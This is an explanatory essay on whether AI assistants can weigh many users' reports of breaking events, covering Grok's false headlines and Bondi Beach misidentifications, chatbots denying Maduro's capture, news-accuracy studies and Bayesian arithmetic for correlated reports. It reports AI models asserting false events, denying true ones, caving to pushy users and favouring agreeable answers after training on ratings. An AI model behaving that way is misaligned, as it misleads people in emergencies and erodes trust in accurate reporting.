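# Can AI assistants safely treat many users' reports as evidence about breaking events?

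## What does it mean to treat users' reports as evidence?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are programs that answer questions in conversation. Each runs on a language model, a system that learned to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. People's messages to these assistants sometimes contain news. A person who felt the floor shake may ask an assistant about it before any news outlet or public agency has reported it, and the question itself provides information about what may have happened.

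Suppose that within three minutes forty people in one city tell an assistant that they felt an explosion, and no news source mentions one. The forty messages are user testimony: what users tell an assistant, or post in public, about something they say they saw, felt or heard of. The explosion, if there was one, is a breaking event, meaning an event so recent that official or news confirmation is missing or incomplete. To treat the messages as evidence is to let them change how likely the explosion seems, by an amount that depends on how the messages came about. That leaves room between taking the users' word for it and ignoring them. (An assistant "believes" in an event, in the sense used here, when its answers treat the event as real.)

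### Why an assistant is badly placed to judge

An assistant cannot look out of a window, as someone in that city could, and its training data holds little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs for seven Claude models, ranging from August 2023 to January 2026, and warns that the models may lack information about later events. The exact date makes no difference for an explosion three minutes ago, since no training data could cover it.

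Web search fills part of the gap, but assistants don't search for every question. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) explains that live search uses computing resources and slows the answer, so companies use automated routing, with undisclosed rules, to determine when a question needs it. The routing can fail to trigger a search when the training data is too old to answer the question. In the forty-report case, even an immediate news search finds nothing, because nobody has written the article yet.

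An assistant also has trouble knowing how many people are reporting an event, because it usually sees one conversation at a time. An emergency dispatcher who takes forty calls in three minutes knows that there were forty. If the same forty people told an assistant instead, it would have only one person's word in each conversation and would not see the other thirty-nine reports.

Providers write system prompts, the standing instructions they place ahead of every conversation, with this weakness in mind. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) notes, in a passage on users' mental states, that Claude's understanding of a situation depends on what the user tells it, which Claude cannot verify. Claude has the same problem when a user reports an explosion. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), in its version of November 9, gives the end of May as the model's reliable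 cutoff and tells Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it cannot verify without search. This seems sensible for a single unsupported report. But when forty people report the same event in separate conversations, the fortieth gets the same answer as the first.

The Opus 5 prompt also contains a manual exception. Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on June 12, 2026 and restored it on July 1, after the cutoff, so it added a notice telling Claude to confirm the suspension if asked. This works when the provider already knows what happened and has time to write it down, which isn't the case three minutes after people hear a bang.

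### How many users' claims can reach one model

There are four routes by which the claims of many people can get past the wall between conversations:

- Public posts found by search: while it prepares an answer, the assistant searches a social network and reads what people are posting there.
- Shared memory: the assistant stores information from some users' conversations and draws on it when answering others.
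- Training on user feedback: the provider turns users' reactions to answers into a signal that adjusts the next version of the model.
- The provider's own analysis: the company runs software over many conversations at once, and its staff examine the patterns.

Products already use all four in some form, but they differ a great deal in what they could do with the forty reports.

Searching public posts comes closest to what the case needs. xAI's *X Search* describes a tool that lets Grok search current posts on X by keyword or by meaning, sort keyword results by most recent, and fetch a post together with its replies and the posts it answers. An assistant with such a tool could find dozens of strangers describing the same bang within minutes. But if the forty people told only the assistant, a search of X would not find their reports.

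Shared memory exists inside organizations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced a version of Claude that works in a team's channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. One Claude serves everyone in a channel and remembers what it learns. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, the product is in public beta, and Claude remembers what it learns in public channels and can use it in every channel of the same workspace. So an employee's remark about an explosion in a public channel could in principle affect the answer a colleague gets in another channel. The remark would not reach the other thirty-eight people in the city if they work elsewhere.

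Broader sharing is still limited to research proposals, which have had other aims. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pool of shared experience called ShareMem, because agents serving different users keep separate histories. The pool holds know-how, such as a procedure for completing a task on a website. Each user's preferences stay in that user's own memory, and the design does not include reports of outside events. Even for know-how, the quality of the source limited how much sharing helped.

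Training on user feedback is too slow to help in the first three minutes of a breaking event. The fastest published cycle is for a coding assistant. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses into reward signals and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and that such ratings can favor more agreeable answers. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Ratings also measure how users feel about an answer, which is poor evidence of whether an event happened. If an assistant tells forty people that it cannot confirm an explosion and thirty of them press thumbs-down, the ratings show only that thirty users were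 annoyed, as they would be whether or not there was an explosion.

The provider's own analysis is the only route that starts from private conversations and can count them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to summarize conversations, group similar ones and label each group. Anthropic also explains the system to its users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is hardly an obstacle. In one case, the system found a large group of conversations across many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern led Anthropic to investigate and remove the accounts. Staff also ran the system in the months before the 2024 US elections to look for harms that nobody had predicted.

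Forty people reporting an explosion would form the same kind of pattern, visible only across many conversations. But Clio, as Anthropic describes it, would work poorly as an alarm. Its results go to staff and do not feed into the answers users are receiving. It does not support analysis by geography, which would be needed to tell that the reports come from one city. The step that summarizes each conversation can miss new developments in the news, and Anthropic takes no automated enforcement action based on a grouping alone. An assistant that used such an analysis to learn in real time that thirty-nine other people nearby had just said the same thing would be a new product. The pattern is also ambiguous, because many accounts with one message led Anthropic to a coordinated network in the keyword case, and reports of a real explosion would look much the same at first.

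### What the forty reports depend on

If an assistant can see all forty reports, their value as evidence depends on a few factors that statisticians and investigators have long had names for.

The base rate is how often an event of this kind happens in a given place and period, before counting any reports. If an explosion that people can feel across several neighborhoods occurs in this city about once in two years, then a random three-minute window has roughly one chance in 350,000 of containing one. The reports may well be strong enough evidence to outweigh those odds, but an assistant that ignores the base rate will conclude too often that an explosion has happened.

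A report's likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the report is if the event happened as if it did not. People also say they felt an explosion on ordinary days, because of fireworks, thunder or a dropped dumpster, or because they want to see what the assistant will answer. If a user is 100 times as likely to send such a message just after a real explosion as in an ordinary three minutes, that message has a likelihood ratio of 100. A lack of news coverage has a likelihood ratio too. Three minutes in, it is about equally likely with or without an explosion, so it is almost no evidence either way. If there were still no coverage the next morning, that would be strong evidence against an explosion.

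Public health agencies use a similar idea in VAERS, the US system that collects reports of health problems after vaccination. Many of the reported illnesses would have occurred anyway, so *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out that the important signal is an abnormally high rate of reports about a particular vaccine. The paper adds that analysts could have confirmed more quickly which group of people was affected by myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, if they had broken down the VAERS reports of it by demographic group. For the explosion, the useful breakdown would be by place and minute, because forty messages from around one rail yard are a different finding from forty scattered across the city.

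Counting reports makes sense only if they are not copies of each other. Reports are independent when their errors have no common cause, because each person observed the event separately. Forty people in forty apartments who each felt their own windows rattle come close to this. If one person posted about an explosion and the other thirty-nine read the post before writing, the forty reports contain only one observation, even if the thirty-nine are sincere. Identical wording is some evidence of copying, but people who felt the same jolt also tend to use the same words.

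To tell these situations apart, an assistant needs to know each report's provenance, meaning where it came from and what it was derived from. For a message about the explosion, this includes when and where the person wrote it, and whether they felt something or read about it. A typed sentence contains little of this information. The assistant can ask, "Did you feel it yourself?", and a search tool can recover some of the provenance by retrieving earlier posts in a thread, but if the person heard the news from a neighbor, there is no record to retrieve.

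Corroboration is support for a claim from another source that does not derive from the first. A seismometer trace at the right minute or a fire department's dispatch log would corroborate the forty reports. A news article containing the line "residents report an explosion on social media" would not, if the residents are the same forty people. Because the article looks like a second, more reputable source, provenance matters for articles as much as for messages.

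### Two ways to be wrong

An assistant can believe in an event that did not happen, or it can deny one that did. The harms fall on different people.

If an assistant tells users that there has been an explosion when there has not, some will flee, tie up emergency lines, or frighten their relatives. Anyone the rumor blames is even worse off. The mistake also harms people who never reported anything, because the assistant may repeat the story to every user in the city who asks, and they receive it as the assistant's answer rather than a stranger's claim.

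An assistant that wrongly denies an event hurts the users who were right about it. A user who smells gas after an explosion may stay in the building if the assistant says nothing happened. After chatbots denied the US capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026, CJR argued that such confident denials risk persuading users that someone has manipulated them. A user who believes this then doubts a true report, and perhaps the honest source it came from.

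A third possible answer is that the assistant does not know. In the forty-report case, "I can find no confirmation of an explosion" is true, while "there was no explosion" goes beyond the assistant's evidence. Declining to judge technically avoids both errors, but it delays users who need to decide right now whether to leave, and an assistant that always declines makes no use of the reports, however many it receives. Requiring more reports before treating an event as real would lead the assistant to believe fewer false events but miss more true ones.

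### Three things to infer

An assistant that receives forty messages like "I felt an explosion" could draw at least three conclusions: that people are reporting an explosion, that something happened, and that it had a particular cause.

People can be right that something happened but wrong about what it was. On May 30, 2026, people from Vermont to Delaware reported a boom over New England that shook buildings. Many residents thought it was an earthquake and filed reports with the US Geological Survey, according to This Was News' *News on May 31, 2026* (2026), a daily digest of headlines. Officials confirmed that there had been no seismic activity. Others thought the boom sounded like thunder, according to WSHU's *The boom over Cape Cod* (2026). It came from a meteor about three feet wide that exploded near the border of Massachusetts and New Hampshire.

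People are far more likely to report a jolt after a meteor than on a quiet afternoon, so many such reports together are strong evidence that something occurred. But they are about as likely to report one after a small earthquake or a distant blast, so the likelihood ratio between these causes is close to one, and more reports do little to distinguish them. Thousands of people in separate houses did not copy each other, so their reports were independent evidence of whether there had been a boom. Their reports of its cause were not independent, because they all relied on the same misleading sensation and their errors had the same source.

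Official statements need the same care. The announcement of "no seismic activity" that afternoon was correct, but it ruled out only one possible cause. An assistant that read it and told users that nothing had happened would have denied a real event.

From the forty messages, an assistant could say almost at once that many people in the city are reporting a blast. Whether it can conclude that there was a physical event depends on how independent the reports are and how rare such events are there. To identify the cause, it will usually need data from an instrument or an account from someone who can see the site. Even saying that many people are reporting a blast carries some risk, since a frightened reader is likely to take that to mean there was one.

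## How have deployed assistants handled breaking events?

On April 4, 2024, the main page of X carried the headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles," although there had been no strike. Grok, which X had just begun using to summarize trending topics, generated the headline from many users' posts.

According to Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024), the false story began to trend after a burst of posts in which accounts with paid blue check marks pasted the same text. An unverified video of explosions circulated with it. X's software apparently treated the burst as a news story and created a page, for which Grok wrote the headline and summary. Mashable inferred these steps from what it saw on the site and from X's description of the feature. Human editors did this work at Twitter until Elon Musk laid them off after buying the company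 in 2022.

An editor would probably have noticed that the posts were copies. Israel had just bombed Iran's embassy in Syria, and that kind of tension makes both real attacks and false reports of them more likely. The headline also left out who was making the claim. "Users claim that Iran has struck Tel Aviv" would have been true. X's safeguard was small print under the summary, warning that Grok could make mistakes and asking readers to verify its output. Mashable reported no correction from X, and the next day the company opened Grok to all its Premium subscribers.

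That was an early version of Grok, and both the model and the product have changed a lot. Grok has been free to everyone on X since March 2025. Users can tag it in any thread and get a public reply, so it now writes a separate answer for each person who asks.

### One fake video, 312 replies

The Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, studied Grok's replies in the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Its report, *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, drew on about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish from June 12 to 15. The researchers used a language model to sort the posts. It flagged nearly 130,000 as related to the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

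An AI-generated video that supposedly showed a wrecked airport in Tel Aviv got over 6.8 million views on X. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged people to check with Grok. He tagged Grok himself, and it contradicted him. Other users then tagged Grok 353 times about the video, and it answered 312 times.

Grok's replies about the video contradicted one another, sometimes within a minute. Some denied that anything had hit the airport, and others said it had been damaged. Some attributed the damage to a real Houthi missile attack on the airport on May 4. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and a few of these cited text that did not appear in the video. Before X attached a correction to the post, 31 percent of Grok's replies treated the video as genuine footage of damage in Tel Aviv.

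At that rate, if the replies vary independently and three people each ask once, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of them gets a false confirmation. That person can post the reply as proof. The 312 replies all come from one system looking at one video, so they can't substitute for 312 witnesses.

The correction was a community note, a short comment that X attaches to a post when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Before the note appeared, Grok had little evidence except the video and the claims around it. The note was up by 2:39 p.m. Eastern time, and Grok began citing it at 2:40. Grok went on to use the note as evidence 67 times, and its replies became more accurate, although some still called the footage real.

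Accurate news did not always help. When users asked about another AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok said in several replies that it was authentic and cited CBS News, CNN and Newsweek. Those outlets had reported real strikes, but not the one in the video, so their articles were not evidence that it was authentic.

Grok made a similar mistake nine months later. In March 2026, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, users asked it about a video of a large fire that a post said was in Tel Aviv. Grok described firefighters at work in Tel Aviv and called the scene consistent with reports of falling Iranian missile debris. The fire was at Glasgow's Central Station. The reply later disappeared, but Grok then wrongly identified the video as a 2024 residential fire in Tel Aviv.

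Grok was more consistent on a claim that could not be checked from footage. A post alleged that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies about it and found that they consistently said the claim could not be verified.

### Both errors after one attack

On December 14, 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, tackled one of them and took his gun, and video of this was on X about an hour later. Over the next day, Grok made false claims and denied true ones.

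A website posing as a news outlet misidentified the bystander as Edward Crabtree, an IT professional who did not exist. The article was on X by 9:46 p.m., about three hours after the attack began, according to Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025). By around 11 p.m., 7News had identified al-Ahmed and experts had exposed the site as fake, according to Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X’s Community Notes*. Grok first named Crabtree at 12:25 a.m., more than an hour after the correct name was available.

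Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* reports that Grok had earlier correctly named al-Ahmed when a user asked for the hero's "real name". A second user then gave it the contents of the fake article, and Grok switched to Crabtree, adding that the prime minister had visited him. Grok had given a user's text more weight than the reporting of established news organizations.

Checking where the article came from would have exposed it as fake. The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025) reported that the site's address had been registered that same Sunday. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, a roundup of fact-checks by European broadcasters, added that the supposed reporter's photograph changed each time the page reloaded.

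Grok's correction was slow and uneven, even though users kept telling it that it was wrong. After an hour or so, its answers began to hedge between the two names, and then they called the Crabtree story "AI-generated fake news." At 4 a.m. it was still giving some people the false name. When journalists asked xAI for an explanation, they got an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies." Startup Daily's writer doubted that Grok's version had spread far, because most people who summoned it seemed to want support for what they already believed.

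Grok also rejected real footage. It described the video of al-Ahmed disarming the gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, and suggested it might be staged. The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that Grok said another scene from the attack came from a cyclone earlier that year, and that it labeled an authentic photo of an injured survivor "staged" or "fake," which people then shared to argue that he was an actor.

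Grok changed its answer about the cyclone only after a user pressed it to look again. It had also given in to a user about Crabtree, but that time it replaced a true answer with a false one. An assistant that gives in to whoever pushes will correct some errors and create others, and a user's persistence is poor evidence that the user is right.

False reports of further attacks at Dover Heights and Double Bay were also spreading, and police denied the Dover Heights report. An assistant reading X that night would have found posts about one real attack mixed with posts about others that never happened.

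### Denying the capture of a president

On January 3, 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Brian Barrett of Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and blamed the user's confusion on causes such as sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, whose maker advertises live web sources, answered that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and suggested that reports to the contrary were probably misinformation. Marcus pointed out in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's Gemini got the news right.

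The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Without a search, such a model can judge a later event only by how likely it seemed beforehand, and the United States very rarely seizes a sitting president. That low base rate was a reasonable starting point, but ChatGPT and Perplexity based their answers on it alone when reputable news organizations had already published the story and one successful search would have corrected them.

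CJR called the failure a product defect because the companies' products could search. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched and answered correctly. They concluded that the software had been inconsistent about when to search, since OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Marcus had already found that the problem was gone a couple of hours after reading about the test, and he suspected that OpenAI's staff had patched it by hand. A manual patch would fix answers about one famous event, while making the software better at deciding when to search would also help with later events.

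Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that a third reason was that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud." CJR explains that such a flag can lead a system to use fewer resources on the answer. If the system flagged the question because it was strange, the effect was perverse, because a strange claim about current events needs more checking than an ordinary one.

Searching did not always lead an assistant to the correct answer. In a separate test that Republic World (2026) reported on January 5, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all confirmed the capture and cited several sources. ChatGPT also drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture, but it presented them as speculative and rejected the question's premise.

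### A model that doubted the date

Google's Gemini 3 had made a purer form of this error two months earlier. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before its release on November 18, 2025, and it would not accept that the year was 2025, as Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) recounts. Its training data ran only through 2024, and Karpathy was using it without an internet connection. He tried repeatedly to prove the date, but the model treated his efforts as attempts to mislead it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accepted the date and apologized once it could reach live information.

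The episode matters for user testimony because it shows what happens when a model assumes that a user is playing a trick. Under that assumption, the user is about as likely to produce convincing evidence for a false claim as for a true one. The evidence then has a likelihood ratio close to one, and more of it from the same person changes nothing. The model needed a source that it did not think the user controlled.

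Giving a model the correct date did not always keep it from treating real events as fiction. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3's system prompt contained the correct date. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model still concluded that it should treat the author's nonfiction AI newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario."

### How often assistants get the news right

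These incidents cannot be used to estimate how often assistants fail, because people write about a chatbot's mistakes but rarely about the times it correctly confirms an earthquake. Grok is also overrepresented, partly because its replies on X are public and researchers can collect them by the hundred thousand, while ChatGPT's mistakes mostly stay in private conversations. Other products invent events too. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes one case.

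To estimate a failure rate, researchers have to choose the questions before they know which ones will produce failures. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 days in February 2026 in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Each day they collected articles from six regional BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and used a language model to write 25 multiple-choice questions per service. Each question had five options and was about a specific detail, such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Six chatbots with web search each answered all 2,100 questions, usually within a day of publication.

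Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of questions correctly, and three other chatbots exceeded 90%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. Accuracy was about ten percentage points lower in Hindi than in any other language, mainly because the chatbots found English sources that gave different details.

Multiple-choice questions overstate the systems' accuracy because the correct answer is among the options. In a one-day check without answer options, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. The choice of the BBC probably also raised accuracy, since search engines index it well.

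When the study switched search off, the models' accuracy on the US and Canadian questions dropped by 31 to 46 percentage points. They still got 51% to 61% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, because many stories were new developments in situations they already knew about. Models have less relevant knowledge to draw on when an event has no such background, like a sudden explosion.

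Most errors began with the search. In 39% of them the chatbot found nothing adequate, and in another 33% it found a related source with different details. Only 8% came from the chatbot overriding retrieved evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. This suggests that resistance to evidence like Gemini 3's is fairly uncommon once a search returns a relevant article.

The chatbots were much less accurate when the question contained a mistake. Over four days, the researchers altered one detail in questions about real US and Canadian news. One question attributed a finding about the policy plan Project 2025 to the Heritage Foundation, when the article had credited the Center for Progressive Reform. The chatbots could also choose a sixth option, that there was not enough information to answer. For 100 questions per model, the researchers also checked whether the chatbot noticed the false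 premise.

| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary questions, all regions | Correct on questions with a false premise | Flagged or corrected the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 did barely better than chance, and it accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Noticing the false premise and choosing the right answer were partly separate skills. Grok often chose the right answer without pointing out the false premise, while Claude often pointed it out and then chose the wrong answer. Someone asking about a breaking event may benefit more from the warning than from the right answer, because they at least learn that part of their story is doubtful.

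Suzgun and colleagues present these results as suggestive, since the altered questions were few, in English and written to mislead. The questions also put false details into real events, and wholly invented events may be easier for a chatbot to reject. But the same models did well on the ordinary questions, whose premises were true and often surprising. The false-premise results therefore don't show that an assistant must either believe everything or doubt everything, at least when an article exists to check against.

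### Later tests

Other tests in 2026 gave less consistent results. In January, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots over 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

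Forum AI also ranked the products very differently from Suzgun and colleagues. According to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, ChatGPT came first for factual accuracy with 91.1%, and Grok came last with 57.1%. The studies used different questions, scoring and model versions, so neither ranking is a reliable guide to which assistant to trust during the next emergency.

Two tests published in late August had conflicting results. NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines with false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. But the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that multiple models repeated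 false online claims about subjects such as wars and AI-generated images, both before and after Full Fact had published articles about the claims. This suggests that a published correction helps only if the assistant finds and uses it.

Nearly all the questions in these tests had answers that someone had already established, unlike the case of the forty people reporting an explosion. None of the tests gave an assistant many users' separate reports of an event that the news had not covered, and none of the incidents involved pooled private conversations. The posts that misled Grok were public, and some of the people who wrote them wanted views or an argument. A person who privately asks an assistant whether that bang was an explosion has less reason to exaggerate and cannot see other users' messages to copy them. Such messages may be better evidence than posts on X, but these cases do not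 show how much better.

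## How much should many matching reports change a belief?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, answers this with arithmetic once the likelihood ratios are known. The simplest version uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the reports = odds before × ratio of report 1 × ratio of report 2 × …

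Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the reports are independent.

In the explosion example, suppose that before anyone reports a blast, the chance that one happened in this place within these few minutes is 1 in 10,000. The assistant asks people nearby whether they just heard a bang. After a real explosion, 65% of them would say yes, and on an ordinary evening 35% would, because cities are noisy. Each yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Fifteen independent yeses multiply the odds by roughly 10,800, which raises the probability to about 52%.

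Now suppose each report has a ratio of 100. Two reports are enough to reach about 50%, and three reach about 99%.

| Independent reports | Probability of an explosion, ratio 0.65/0.35 | Probability of an explosion, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 99% |
| 10 | 4.7% | over 99.99% |
| 15 | 52% | over 99.99% |
| 20 | 96% | over 99.99% |

Each weak yes multiplies the odds by the same 1.86, but the effect is hard to see while the probability is tiny, so early reports seem to do almost nothing and later ones a great deal. A no multiplies the odds by 0.35/0.65, so it cancels one yes, and fifteen yeses with five noes are worth only ten yeses. Since about 35% of people would say no even after a real explosion, the assistant would have to ask about fifty people to expect fifteen more yeses than noes.

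An error in the base rate matters less than an error in the likelihood ratio, which enters the calculation again with every report. If the explosion were 35 times rarer, at 1 in 350,000, one extra strong report or six extra weak ones would more than offset the difference.

### What makes a single report strong

A report can be strong evidence even if very few witnesses would send it, because its strength depends mostly on how rarely people send such reports by mistake. Suppose one user in 10,000 messages the assistant about an explosion within three minutes of a real one, and one in a million sends such a message in an ordinary three minutes. A user is then 100 times as likely to send the message after an explosion as at an ordinary time.

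Mistaken reports are rarest when the experience is sudden, unmistakable and local. A sudden event ties the report to a particular minute, and few mistaken reports arrive in any one minute. An unmistakable sensation, like a wall moving, has few other everyday causes. Only people in one area can witness a local event, so a report from there stands out because few similar messages normally come from that area. "My internet is slow" meets none of these conditions, because people write it all day, everywhere, for many reasons.

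People rarely make up a message such as "the president has been captured" by accident, so the ratio for a single message might look high. But hardly anyone who sends it saw the capture, and their messages may all go back to one article or post.

The ratio also depends on which two possibilities it compares. For instance, the reports of a boom over New England were strong evidence that something had happened but did little to distinguish a meteor from an earthquake.

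### When the errors have a common cause

The fifteen people who said yes may have heard the same truck backfire, or read the same post before they answered. Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if people's errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. If there are k reports and every pair has the same correlation, the effective number of reports is

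k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The formula is easiest to understand for a numerical estimate, such as how strong a tremor was. Each person's estimate contains an error that everyone shares and an error of their own. Averaging k estimates divides the variance of the personal error by k but does not reduce the variance of the shared error. The variance of the average, as a fraction of one person's variance, is therefore ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. Dividing 1 by that fraction gives the formula. As k grows, the personal part approaches zero and the effective number approaches 1/ρ.

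With ρ = 0.2, the fifteen weak reports count as about four independent ones. Raising 1.86 to that power instead of the fifteenth gives a factor of about 11.5, so the probability of an explosion falls from 52% to about 0.1%. Forty reports count as 4.5 and a thousand as just under five, so however many reports arrive, the probability stays below about 0.2%.

Correlation matters less when reports are strong, because five independent strong reports are already far more than enough to make the event likely. But at ρ = 0.5, the formula counts any number of reports as at most two independent ones, so even a million strong reports would leave the probability at about 50%.

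*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that the formula is exact when the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with equal variances and equal correlations. For yes-or-no reports, it is only a guide. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) applies the same discount to yes-or-no judgments and calls it a heuristic that is correct when ρ is 0 and as ρ approaches 1, and interpolates between those points.

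Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how far off the formula can be. In their model, a source answers a yes-or-no question, rightly or wrongly, and three reports repeat its answer but occasionally flip it at random. Each report is right 65% of the time, like the weak reports here. If the correlation is 0.3, three agreeing reports are worth 1.70 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.88. At 0.6, they are worth 1.27, while the formula gives 1.36.

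The gap widens with more reports. In the same model with a correlation of 0.2, fifteen agreeing reports count as only about 2.1 independent ones, roughly half of what the formula gives, and the probability of an explosion is about 0.04%. This is because fifteen agreeing reports make it practically certain what the source's answer was, but the source is right about 79% of the time, and a sixteenth report doesn't help show whether it was right in this case. The formula's 0.1% is therefore somewhat high, although an explosion remains very unlikely under either calculation.

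In practice, the correlation varies between pairs of reports. People in one building share more sources of error than people several miles apart, so Wu's version applies the discount within each group of reports that share an origin and then adds the groups together. With a correlation of 0.5, fifteen reports from one building count as fewer than two independent reports, while three reports from each of five unconnected buildings count as seven and a half. An assistant that already has fifteen reports from one building would learn more from one report across town than from fifty more from that building.

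All of this assumes that ρ is known, but Bara proves that it cannot in general be determined from the reports' content alone. An assistant that assumes ρ = 0 because it sees no sign of copying has no evidence for that assumption, which affects the result more than any other choice in the calculation.

### Counting reports at a very large service

The calculation so far also ignores everyone who reported nothing. This is a serious mistake if 250,000 people in the city use the assistant and three of them mention an explosion, though it is harmless if the assistant only had contact with three people.

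In Wu's example, each source asserts a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false, and the claim starts with a probability of 20%. If two of three sources assert it, the probability rises to about 39%. If two of six do, it falls to about 0.1%, because four sources that would probably have asserted a true claim did not. A rule that counts only assertions would treat these cases the same. Wu adds that a missing assertion counts as evidence only if the source had the chance to make it, so a document that a search never retrieved is not evidence against the claim.

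At the rates given above, a real explosion in the city would bring about 25 messages in three minutes from the 250,000 users, while an ordinary three minutes would bring an average of 0.25. Each message still has a ratio of 100, but three messages are far fewer than an explosion should produce. If people decide independently whether to write, three messages are about 56,000 times as likely on an ordinary evening as after an explosion. The assistant needs eight messages before an explosion becomes more likely than not, rather than the two or three that seemed to be enough before.

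That result depends on knowing how many messages a real explosion would bring, and nobody knows this precisely. A small explosion might bring five. Few people would have time to type anything in the first twenty seconds, so a lack of reports then would mean little and would not justify rejecting the event. Still, the example shows that a fixed threshold, such as three reports, cannot suit both a village and a large city.

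A larger service receives more false reports on a day when nothing happens. At the same rate of mistakes, 25 million users would send about 25 mistaken explosion reports every three minutes, or 12,000 a day. Forty reports in three minutes across the whole service would happen by chance once or twice a day, but the same number from one city that normally sends one every twelve minutes would be extraordinary. So the useful test compares the rate of reports with the usual rate for that place, kind of event and time. On New Year's Eve, for instance, the usual rate of explosion reports is much higher.

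Even a good test of this kind produces many false alarms if it runs often enough. Suppose a provider monitors 1,000 topics and tests each one every minute, and the test has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of sounding an alarm when nothing unusual is happening. A day has 1,440 minutes, so:

1,000 topics × 1,440 tests a day × 1/10,000 = 144 false alarms a day

If six real events also occur that day and the test detects all of them, 24 out of 25 alarms will still be false. This average holds even if the topics are related, although the false alarms would then arrive in bunches. Getting down to one false alarm a day would require a false-alarm chance of about 1 in 1.4 million per test. A threshold that strict will miss smaller events and detect large ones later, so the right setting depends on how sure the assistant needs to be before it acts.

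### Condorcet's jury and its shared evidence

An older argument for trusting large numbers of people comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their votes are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the votes behave like tosses of a coin biased toward the truth.

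If 15 people are each right 65% of the time, the majority is right about 89% of the time. With 101 people, that rises to about 99.9%.

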